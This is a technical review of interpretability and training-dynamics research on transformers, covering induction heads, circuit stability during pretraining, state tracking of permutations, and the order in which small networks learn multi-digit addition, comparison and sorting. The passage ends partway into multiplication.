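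Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled example answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

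In seven of 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap with the top 2% of function-vector heads, which represent tasks. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties tended to occur together. The top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector measure. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some that represent tasks.

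Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by keeping the top heads of one kind intact while they removed the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. The gap grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally.

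The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as in-context learning. Chen and colleagues also measured the loss difference, so their data experiments don't show that induction heads drive few-shot accuracy.

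Many function-vector heads began training with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The order of events is consistent with this, but a direct test would have to suppress induction during training and check whether function-vector heads still formed.

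### Circuits that outlast their components

Heads often change roles during pretraining, so a circuit found at one checkpoint may not describe the model later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

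Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Heads with other functions also tended to appear at similar times regardless of model size, just before or along with the abilities that use them. Above a certain size, bigger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. All the models trained on the same data, so the frequency of useful examples may determine how soon they learn.

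The most detailed analysis concerned sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works in three stages:

1. Induction heads provide information about the repeated name, John.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to direct later attention away from John.
3. "Name-mover" heads copy Mary to the output, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

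Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, yet the model remained good at the task. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues patched the connections between its stages at many checkpoints. They compared each connection's effect on the answer with the combined effect of everything that could act at that point. The expected connections generally accounted for more than half of that combined effect, and the heads in the last stage for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly stable when individual heads changed.

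This result supports the claim that an algorithm can persist when the components that implement it change, but only for one easy task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues warn that several algorithms may solve a harder task, and that models might switch between them.

In the preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found similar turnover among induction heads themselves. Xu examined ten checkpoints from each of three open models, all with about a billion active parameters. The ability to copy appeared early, but of all the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In OLMo 1B, new heads joined but none dropped out. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads lost the induction pattern.

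Some of these heads had stopped contributing to the task, but others had taken on a different role in the circuit. In Pythia 1B, removing three of the early heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same heads at the end of training did no harm. By then they put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contained, a pattern known as an attention sink. In OLMoE, one former induction head now attended from each token to its previous occurrence. A search based only on attention patterns would have missed it because it no longer looked like an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

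Some kinds of copying head form later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted the heads in the language model OLMo-2 that fetch relevant information from long prompts, called retrieval heads. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion training tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. This result comes from a single training run, a common limitation of pretraining studies. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints of large models, and that access to more than one run is rarer still.

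### Measuring change without a known circuit

Tigges and Xu could follow these heads because they already had tests for what each kind of head does. The local learning coefficient needs no such knowledge. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a checkpoint. Consider all the small changes to the weights that raise the loss by less than some amount ε. Together they fill a region whose volume shrinks with ε, roughly in proportion to

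ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight is free to vary. The region is then a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. If the loss is w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), and λ is ¼. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without doing much damage.

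Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so they let the weights take small random steps around the checkpoint, with a constant pull back towards it, and estimate λ from the average rise in loss. The coefficient can change while the loss stays flat, so it can serve as a progress measure during a plateau. But it doesn't identify what the network is learning, and the estimate depends on settings such as the step size and the strength of the pull.

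Sparse dictionaries give a more specific description. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, called features, that can approximate any activation vector by adding up just a few of them. If researchers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 40 in one has no connection with feature 40 in another. In work from 2025, researchers therefore trained a single dictionary on several checkpoints at once. It approximates the activation at checkpoint t as

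f₁·d₁,ₜ + f₂·d₂,ₜ + f₃·d₃,ₜ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on a given input, and d₁,ₜ is that feature's direction at checkpoint t. The strength f₁ is the same at every checkpoint. If the vector for a "repeated name" feature has length 0 after 1 billion tokens and length 3 after 5 billion, the model acquired the feature somewhere in between. If the vector later turns but keeps its length, the model still represents the same information in a different direction.

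Sharing the strengths across checkpoints makes this comparison possible, but it also assumes that each feature responds to the same inputs throughout training. If a feature gradually broadens from exact repeats to similar words, the dictionary may split it in two, so that the change looks like one feature replacing another.

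## Tracking permutations: two algorithms for the same task

An induction head can only find an answer that is already in the text. In state tracking, a network must compute the state of something after a series of changes, such as the value of a variable when a program ends or the position on a chessboard after 20 moves. The answer can depend on every change and may not appear in the input.

Researchers often study state tracking with permutations, which rearrange a fixed set of objects. Suppose three objects start in the order A B C and are rearranged four times.

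| Step | Action | Order afterwards | Swaps the action takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | B A C | 1 |
| 2 | Move the first to the end | A C B | 2 |
| 3 | Swap the first and last | B C A | 1 |
| 4 | Swap the last two | B A C | 1 |

The order of the steps matters, unlike in addition. If step 2 came before step 1, the result would be C B A instead of A C B.

### Three ways to find the final order

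The table follows the sequential algorithm, which updates the order one step at a time. A transformer can do the same, but each update depends on the result of the previous one, so the model needs about one layer per step. It would need about 100 layers for 100 steps, but a small language model has 12.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions first. Whatever the starting order, steps 1 and 2 together swap the last two objects, and steps 3 and 4 together move the last object to the front. A network can work out both combined actions in the same layer, because neither depends on the other. A second layer then combines the two results into a single rule, which takes A B C to B A C. Each layer doubles the number of actions covered, so three layers are enough for eight actions and seven for 100. The intermediate results are rules for rearranging objects, so the network may compute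 the final answer without representing A C B, the order after step 2.

For three objects, a parallel algorithm also works, and it needs the same number of layers for any number of steps. Every action on three objects is some number of rotations (moving the first object to the end), sometimes followed by a flip (swapping the first two). The four steps above are a flip, then a rotation, then a rotation and a flip, then two rotations and a flip. To move all the flips to the end, we reverse each rotation that comes after an odd number of flips. The rotations then add up to −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Three flips have the same effect as one, so A B C becomes B A C. Both counts are sums over the whole input, which attention can compute for every position at once.

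### Why five objects are harder than three

The parallel algorithm works because the permutations of three objects break down into two counters, one that wraps around at 2 and one at 3. Groups that break down into counters like this are called solvable, and the permutations of four objects also form a solvable group. With five objects, 60 of the 120 permutations form a group that cannot be broken down further, so the method fails.

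The evidence that no other fixed-depth method works comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, using gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ contains problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger, though this has not been proved.

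A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A fixed-depth transformer that could compose these permutations for inputs of every length would therefore show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. The argument does not rule out success at any particular length, such as 100, and it does not apply to a model that writes out the order of the objects after each step.

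Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough for any task with a finite number of states. Each input acts as a table showing which state leads to which, and a transformer can combine neighbouring tables in a tree. They call every solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is exactly correct. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction that handles n inputs with

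4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. This comes to 33 layers for 128 inputs and 37 for 256. Depth matters because the alternative can be enormous width. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with the sequence length to learn such tasks perfectly.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every task, including tracking permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although training was unstable. On parity, accuracy fell when the proportion of ones differed from that in training, probably because the network counted the ones and some totals were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply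 on longer sequences.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) measured the fewest layers needed to reach 90% accuracy on three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, a solvable group in which order matters, and the 60 permutations of five objects described above. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both groups in which order matters, although the complexity argument predicts this only for the permutations.

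Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether a fixed-depth solution for the solvable group did not exist or was just hard to learn. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) later proved that fixed-depth transformers with an idealised form of attention can handle every solvable group. So a solution probably exists but is hard to learn, although the proof does not cover ordinary attention.

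### What each algorithm would look like inside a network

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines which algorithm transformers learn to use for this task. The researchers took Pythia and GPT-2 models, some pretrained on text and others with random weights, and trained them on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after each permutation. The researchers used a million sequences for each number of objects and held back a tenth of them for analysis.

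Before examining the network's activations, the researchers worked out what probes and patching should find for each algorithm. The patching test uses two sequences that differ only in their first action. The researchers run the network on one sequence, but at a chosen layer they replace its activations at the first few positions with those from the other. They count how many positions they must replace before the network's answer changes to match the other sequence.

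Given eight actions, an associative network has combined actions 1 and 2 at position 2 after one layer, actions 1 to 4 at position 4 after two, and all eight at position 8 after three. The number of positions to replace should therefore double with each layer, whereas in a sequential network it should grow by one per layer. In a parallel network, replacing earlier positions should have no effect after the first few layers, because the last position already contains the answer.

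| Algorithm | Positions to replace | Positions where a probe finds the order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more per layer | One more per layer | Improves with the order, or fails |
| Parallel | All, after a few layers | All, after a few layers | Succeeds after a few layers |
| Associative | Double with each layer | Double with each layer | Improves with the order, or fails |
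| Parity-associative | All for parity, after a few layers; double with each layer for the rest | Double with each layer | Succeeds after a few layers |

The parity-associative algorithm begins by ruling out half the possible orders. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. The final order is odd if an odd number of the actions are odd. The example has three odd actions, so the answer must be B A C, A C B or C B A. With five objects, parity reduces the 120 possible orders to 60. The network then uses a tree to work out which of the remaining orders is correct. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to solve the problem this way.

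### The two mechanisms in trained networks

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. They also found no evidence of a fully parallel one, even for three objects, where it is possible. For every model, probes and patching indicated the same group.

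Further tests separated the groups more clearly. When the two sequences in a patching test had final orders of the same parity, the number of positions that had to be replaced grew exponentially with depth in both groups. When the parities differed, this happened only in the associative models. After about layers 3 to 5, replacing only earlier positions left the parity-associative models with an answer of the wrong parity, because they had already computed parity and the tree did not correct it.

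Probes gave a similar result for three objects, assigning the correct order a probability of one third at about the second layer of the parity-associative models. Parity narrows the six possible orders to three, so one third is the best that a guess based on parity alone can do.

Some early attention heads in these models also attended mainly to odd actions, as expected of heads that count them. In one model for three objects, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd than to even actions at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

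In the parity-associative models, the internal representations of the six possible orders formed a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. In some associative models, a linear probe could not recover parity at any layer, even when the model got the full order right.

Li and colleagues caution that a model can match these patterns without using either algorithm, although any model that does use one must match its patterns. The attention patterns in associative models formed a rough tree with redundant and crossing branches, possibly several overlapping trees. The evidence is strong that these networks combine actions over increasingly long stretches, but it does not establish every operation they perform.

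### Which algorithm a network learns

The associative models generally worked on longer sequences than the parity-associative models. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. The associative models began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length. The parity-associative models began to get the order wrong while still getting parity right, so the second part of their algorithm failed first.

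The difference appeared early in training. Associative models improved on parity and order together, and usually reached a lower loss sooner. Parity-associative models first learned parity for all 100 positions, then the exact order. Parity over a whole input is hard to learn by gradient descent, but these models had a label at every position, including very short prefixes, which may have helped them learn it.

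Architecture and starting weights most influenced which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm after pretraining on text and the parity-associative one from random weights. Model size made little difference. Even two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could learn different algorithms.

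Li and colleagues then changed the training to influence which algorithm a model learned. Training a model to predict parity before it learned the main task led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm. Adding a loss term that made an early layer represent parity had the same effect.

To steer models toward the associative algorithm, the researchers first trained randomly initialized models to predict the next symbol in artificial documents. The symbols were the six permutations of three objects, and certain permutations tended to occur together, as related words do in a text about one topic. When these models were then trained to track permutations, they always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random permutations did not change the proportion of models that learned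 each algorithm, so the statistical structure mattered, though it isn't clear why it favoured the associative one.

The parity experiments show that what a network learns first can determine which algorithm it learns later, but starting with short sequences did not determine it. Of five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and finally 100 actions, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the other. All five mastered 25 actions, but only the two associative models could extend this to 50.

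These results also depended on frequent labels. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the five-object task into transcripts of Python sessions, in which commands rearranged five variables and occasional print statements showed some of their values. A pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters did worse as the print statements became rarer. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that transformers could fail when many labels were missing, while a recurrent network still learned the task.

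### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates at each token, so it can follow the sequential algorithm with a single layer. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer recurrent network learned all three groups at every length tested. But classic recurrent networks are slow to train because they must process tokens one after another.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid this with simpler updates that a computer can calculate in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that both are limited to TC⁰, as transformers are. In their experiments, both models also needed more layers for longer sequences of permutations of five objects.

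Newer designs allow more powerful updates. DeltaNet multiplies its memory at each token by the matrix

I − β·k·kᵀ,

where I leaves the memory unchanged and the network chooses the number β and the direction k, a vector of length 1. For a memory with two values, x and y, and k = (1, −1)/√2, the new values are

x − β(x − y)/2 and y + β(x − y)/2.

Setting β = 1 replaces both values with their average, which erases the difference between them, while β = 2 swaps them exactly. The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1, so one such update could bring two values together but not swap them.

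Siems and colleagues trained DeltaNets with both ranges of β, and a transformer of similar size, on Python transcripts of up to 64 commands. Only the DeltaNet that allowed β up to 2 learned the task reliably, and it also worked on longer transcripts in all five runs. One head in layer 12 set β close to 2 for most tokens. Restricting that head to smaller values damaged performance, while restricting any other head in the layer had no effect.

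Even a suitable architecture does not guarantee high accuracy. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several recurrent models on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512. All the models had low accuracy with five objects, although the main models compared allowed the larger range of β.

### State tracking in text and code

Li and colleagues left open whether language models use either mechanism on ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for step-by-step tracking in pretrained models. Each text described seven boxes, gave instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with a question about one box.

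In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with about 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% by chance. The box's earlier contents did not become decodable in earlier layers than its final contents, though they would have if the model applied the instructions one by one. The model seemed to gather the relevant instructions all at once when it reached the question. It handled removal by marking the removed object, which made that object a less likely answer for any box. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and then confirmed them.

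This differs from both mechanisms in the permutation models, but the task is also easier. The instructions name each object that moves, so a model can often find the answer without following the other boxes. Merrill and colleagues had pointed out that box problems in this style are not among the hardest in NC¹.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used instructions that swap the contents of two boxes without naming those contents. Evidence from four Gemma and Llama models suggested that, when asked what a swapped box held, the models retrieved the answer from the other box's original description, rather than updating the contents at the time of the swap. In Gemma2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. Most of these prompts contained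 only one swap, so they could not show how a model combines several.

"A Fine-Grained Hierarchy" compares six transformer and recurrent architectures on StateBench, a code benchmark whose tasks range from variables that never change to variables that swap values. Each model had 275 million parameters and was trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at these lengths. Recurrent networks that allowed β up to 2 did, and they stayed accurate on sequences up to about ten times as long. The paper also found many real Python functions in which changing a variable at almost any step could affect the result, so hard state tracking is probably common in code.

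Results for current models are a separate case because these models can write out intermediate steps. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when variables were only overwritten with new values. When variables swapped values or changed based on their own previous values, accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a model with 27 billion parameters on combining two permutations of five objects. It was correct in 3 of 100 cases when it answered directly and in 96 when it wrote out its reasoning. On texts in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times, three of ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered correctly every time by reasoning. Lee also asked seven of the ten only to list the swaps and used a small program to combine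 them, and all seven got every text right. The study comes from a company that develops this method and used only five texts of each length, but these seven models read every swap correctly, so their difficulty was in combining the swaps.

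## Multi-digit addition, comparison and sorting: the order in which parts of a skill are learned

Children learn to add from the right. For 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the units add up to 20, so they write 0 and carry 2. The tens and the carry add up to 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. The hundreds and the carry add up to 17, so the answer is 1740. Every column except the units depends on the carry from the column to its right, so we might expect a network to learn the units digit first and the highest digit last.

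Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found the opposite. They trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four random numbers from 0 to 999, with one token per digit. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units.

The thousands digit is easier to guess than the others, because it can only be 0 to 3 and always guessing 1 is right about 46% of the time. The writing order could also matter, since the network normally writes the highest digit first. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another network to write the answer backwards, so that 1740 became 0471. It still learned the highest digit first, and it took longer to learn the task than the original network.

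The pattern also held after scrambling the output order, reversing the digits of the four numbers and changing the random seed. It was less regular in some variants. With two other ways of encoding token positions, the network had still not learned the units digit after 2 million steps. In an architecture where all the tokens so far can attend to one another, the units digit overtook the tens digit late in training.

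The network's answers were close long before they were exact. The errors formed a bell curve around zero that narrowed from hundreds early in training to roughly 20 or less by step 60,000.

### What one digit reveals about another

Zhao and colleagues explain this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. For quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))],

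where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and its unit is the bit.

When a single column contains two random digits, a and b, the chance of a carry rises from 0% when a is 0 to 90% when a is 9, so the mutual information between a and the carry is 0.28 bits. The mutual information between a and the digit written under the column is 0, because b makes all ten digits equally likely whatever a is. Once the carry is known, it rises to 0.42 bits. For example, if the column produces no carry, a = 9 means that b is 0 and the written digit is 9, while a = 0 still allows any digit.

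The highest digit of a sum is the carry out of the column below it. For four random numbers, Zhao and colleagues prove that the hundreds digit of any one of them helps to predict the thousands digit of the sum. No single digit of the four numbers helps to predict a lower digit of the sum unless the carry out of that sum digit's column is known. Zhao and colleagues propose that the network learns the direct correlation first, and that once it has begun to represent the carry out of the hundreds column, it can learn the hundreds digit, and so on down to the units.

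The units digit has the same difficulty as parity, because any three of the four digits it depends on give no information about it.

Multiplication by a single digit also fits this account. The network learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once, and the units digit of a product does correlate directly with the inputs. For example, a number ending in 0 always gives a product ending in 0.

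Zhao and colleagues also tracked the mutual information between the input digits and the network's predictions. For each digit, the mutual information rose to its level in the data just as the loss fell. This is weak evidence, because any network that predicts a digit correctly must reach that level, however it learned to. They acknowledge that the measurement does not show how the network represents carries.

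### Taking the highest digit out of training

Interventions during training provide a stronger test. If learning the lower digits depends on what the network learns from the higher ones, interfering with a higher digit should hinder learning of those below it. Zhao and colleagues replaced one digit of every training answer with a random digit. Because random digits might disrupt training in general, they also ran separate tests in which they kept the answers correct but left one digit out of the loss. The table shows the results for networks that wrote the units digit first.

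| Change during training | Result for the other digits |
|---|---|
| Random thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units stay near chance |
| Random hundreds digit | Tens error stays above 20%; the network does not learn the units |
| Random tens digit | The network learns all the others |
| Random units digit | The network learns all the others |
| No loss on the thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units errors stay near 90%, which is chance, for 800,000 steps |
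| No loss on the hundreds digit | Tens and units errors stay near 90%; thousands improves but remains unreliable |

The network writes the thousands digit last in this format, so it needed training on the last digit it wrote in order to learn the first. In the normal format, a random thousands digit also kept the network from learning any of the lower digits in practice. A random hundreds digit only slowed learning about fivefold, from 25,000 to 125,000 steps for the tens digit and from 40,000 to 200,000 for the units digit.

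These results show that learning the lower digits depends on training for the highest one, but they don't show that the carry is the reason. At first, each digit is an arbitrary token to the network. Predicting the thousands digit may teach the network which digits are larger, which could help with every column.

The result for a random tens digit doesn't fit the account well either. The carry out of the units column normally affects the tens digit. When that digit is random, the carry is detectable only in the minority of sums where it changes the hundreds digit, yet the network still learned the units.

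### Comparing two numbers

To compare two four-digit numbers, people look for the first digit that differs, and call the numbers equal only if there is none. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to answer ">", "<" or "=" and found that it learned to compare numbers that are close together at the same time as numbers that are far apart.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the network on pairs of numbers that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. The network first became good at pairs that differ in the thousands digit, got worse at them around step 200, and later recovered. The same dip appeared with other random seeds. They attribute the dip to the network learning when to answer "=", which interfered with a comparison it could already make.

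The training data make this plausible. The two numbers were deliberately made equal in a fifth of the 45,000 training pairs, but the sampling rules would produce only about eight pairs that differ in the thousands digit alone. Answering "=" whenever the last three digits matched would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of those cases.

### Sorting and mixed-up numbers

In the sorting task, the network had to put four numbers of three or four digits in ascending order. It first learned where to put the commas, which depends on the lengths of the numbers. It then learned to order the digits at all four places largely in parallel, with the last place lagging.

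For a while, the model combined these skills incorrectly. When sorting 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it often began its list with a 2, as if a small first digit mattered more than the length of the number. At training step 150, it made this mistake in 78% of such tests.

Another kind of error persisted to the end of training. When sorting 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, the network sometimes wrote 6582 and 6689 as the middle two numbers, though neither was in the input. It mixed up numbers in this way in 6.6% of cases where, as here, the middle number with the smaller second digit had the larger last digit. When the same number had both the smaller second digit and the smaller last digit, as with 6582 and 6689, the rate was 3.6%. Both rates are averages over ten late checkpoints, not over separate training runs.

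Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to competition between partly learned skills, and the higher rate for conflicting digits supports this. Sorting each column separately would turn 6589 and 6682 into exactly 6582 and 6689. But in a further test, the errors vanished when the third digits differed, as in 6589 and 6672, which suggests that copying is also involved. A network that finds its place by matching the digit it just wrote could confuse two numbers that share that digit, much as an induction head can follow the wrong earlier match. This explanation is a guess, because nobody examined the attention heads.

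In another experiment, all the numbers had four digits, and the network reached 80% accuracy on ordering first digits in 130 steps instead of 310. It no longer had to learn about length, but it also got far more relevant practice, because only one in 16 of the original examples consisted entirely of four-digit numbers. The faster learning is therefore weaker evidence for competition than it seems.

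### Larger models, scratchpads and word problems

Networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters also learned addition from the highest digit down. So did the pretrained model Pythia-1B, which could not do any of the sums before further training. Pretraining did not make it learn in the order taught in school, from the units up. However, Pythia wrote its answers in the normal format and had not reached full accuracy after 200,000 steps, so its result is less informative than those from the small networks that wrote the units first.

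Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks to write intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad. One format grouped the digits by column before giving the answer, as in this example:

Multi-digit numbers can be added by summing the digits in each place and multiplying each sum by its place value. For example, 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7) = 1740.

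This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000, but the network still learned the highest digit first. The other format also wrote out the column totals, here 100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20), before the answer. With this format, training took only 1,000 steps, and the network learned the thousands digit first, then the three lower digits almost together. This fits the idea that column totals and carries delay learning of the lower digits, though neither format tests the mutual-information account directly.

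Zhao and colleagues took 50 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and added as many as six quantities to each. All ten language models they tested became less accurate, sometimes leaving out a quantity or counting it twice. These errors resemble the mixed-up numbers in sorting, but longer problems also give more chances for mistakes, and the researchers did not observe how the models learned. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so the result does not establish a limit on what current systems can do.

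### When writing the units first helps

Earlier work had found that networks learn addition much better when they write the units digit of the answer first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained a network of the same design and size to add two numbers up to 999. With answers in the normal order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training sums. With reversed answers, the network went from failure to near-perfect accuracy as the number of training sums rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

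Lee and colleagues explain this by what each digit depends on. The highest digit can depend on every digit of both numbers, since 999 + 0 is 999 but 999 + 1 is 1000. If the network starts with the units, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry.

They checked this by replacing the first two digits of an answer with wrong ones and having each network predict the third. The network trained on reversed answers was never off by more than 1, as we would expect if it added the column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong. The network trained on normal answers was within 1 only 62% of the time.

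Part of the advantage came from the "$" at each end of the reversed examples. Adding these signs to the normal examples raised accuracy on normal-order addition from 88% to 98%, but networks still needed fewer examples to learn reversed answers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports the same ranking for sums of three-digit numbers padded to a fixed length. Hiding the earlier answer digits from the network during training also helped, though not as much as reversal. Hiding them may help because a network that sees the leading digits can use them to help predict later ones without learning the full calculation.

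These findings are compatible with the highest-first order because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to get whole answers right, while Zhao and colleagues tracked each digit during training on a million examples. The studies do disagree about the effect of reversing the answer, which helped Lee and colleagues' network but slowed the one Zhao and colleagues trained.

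The training data may explain the learning order. Lee and colleagues included all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and balanced the number of carries, so their network could learn the units column separately. When four numbers below 1,000 are chosen at random, all four have one digit in only one of every 100 million sums. The number of terms may also matter, because four digits are harder to combine than two and can produce a carry of up to 3. But the number of terms cannot explain the order by itself, since Zhao and colleagues also found the highest-first order with two numbers, in both formats.

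### Circuits for adding two numbers

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers and write the answer with the highest digit first. The loss for each digit fell largely independently of the others, and it fell fastest for the highest digit. For each digit, the network learned to add the column before it learned to use the carry.

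Three attention heads supplied the information for each middle digit. For the thousands digit, one head read the thousands column, one the hundreds and one the tens. Ablating the head that read the digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This circuit explains a rare failure on sums such as 445 + 555. The hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so a carry from the units starts a chain of carries that reaches the thousands digit. A network that uses only the two columns to the right of each digit cannot account for the units carry when it predicts the thousands digit. The failure persisted even though Quirke and Barez had added extra examples of such chains to the training data.

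Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a very similar network on the same kind of sum. They too found that each digit had its own learning curve, but their network learned the units digit fastest. They attribute this to the units column needing no carry.

The choice of measure may explain some of the difference. The highest digit of such a sum is always 0 or 1, so guessing evenly between them gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for guessing evenly among ten digits. A low loss is therefore easier to reach on the highest digit. In the network that Quirke and Barez studied, the first and last digits of the answer finished with a loss of 0.001 or less, while the tens digit finished at 0.046. The two one-layer studies also used different mixtures of carries in their training data. Both learning orders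 for addition come from these one-layer networks, and a deeper network could combine columns over several layers.

A network also need not learn the digits in the order it computes them. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that the first layer of a two-layer network mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar division in other models, which compute each column's own carry early and resolve chains of carries only when they produce the answer. The networks that learned the highest digit first may do the same once trained, but Zhao and colleagues did not examine their circuits.

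## Multi-digit multiplication: why training fails and what makes it succeed

When we add two numbers, each column contains one digit from each, and the carry is 0 or 1. When we multiply them, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, so several products can fall in the same column, and the carry can exceed 30. Small transformers that learn addition can fail almost completely at multiplication, but the same network can succeed after a change to its training or to the way the numbers are written.

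### Column sums, carries and running values

Count the digits of each number from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in column i + j. The column sum, sₖ, adds up all the products in column k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢ·bⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the column to the right, rₖ₋₁, gives the running value:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁.

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry:

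cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10 and rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋.

For 47 × 86, the calculation runs as follows.

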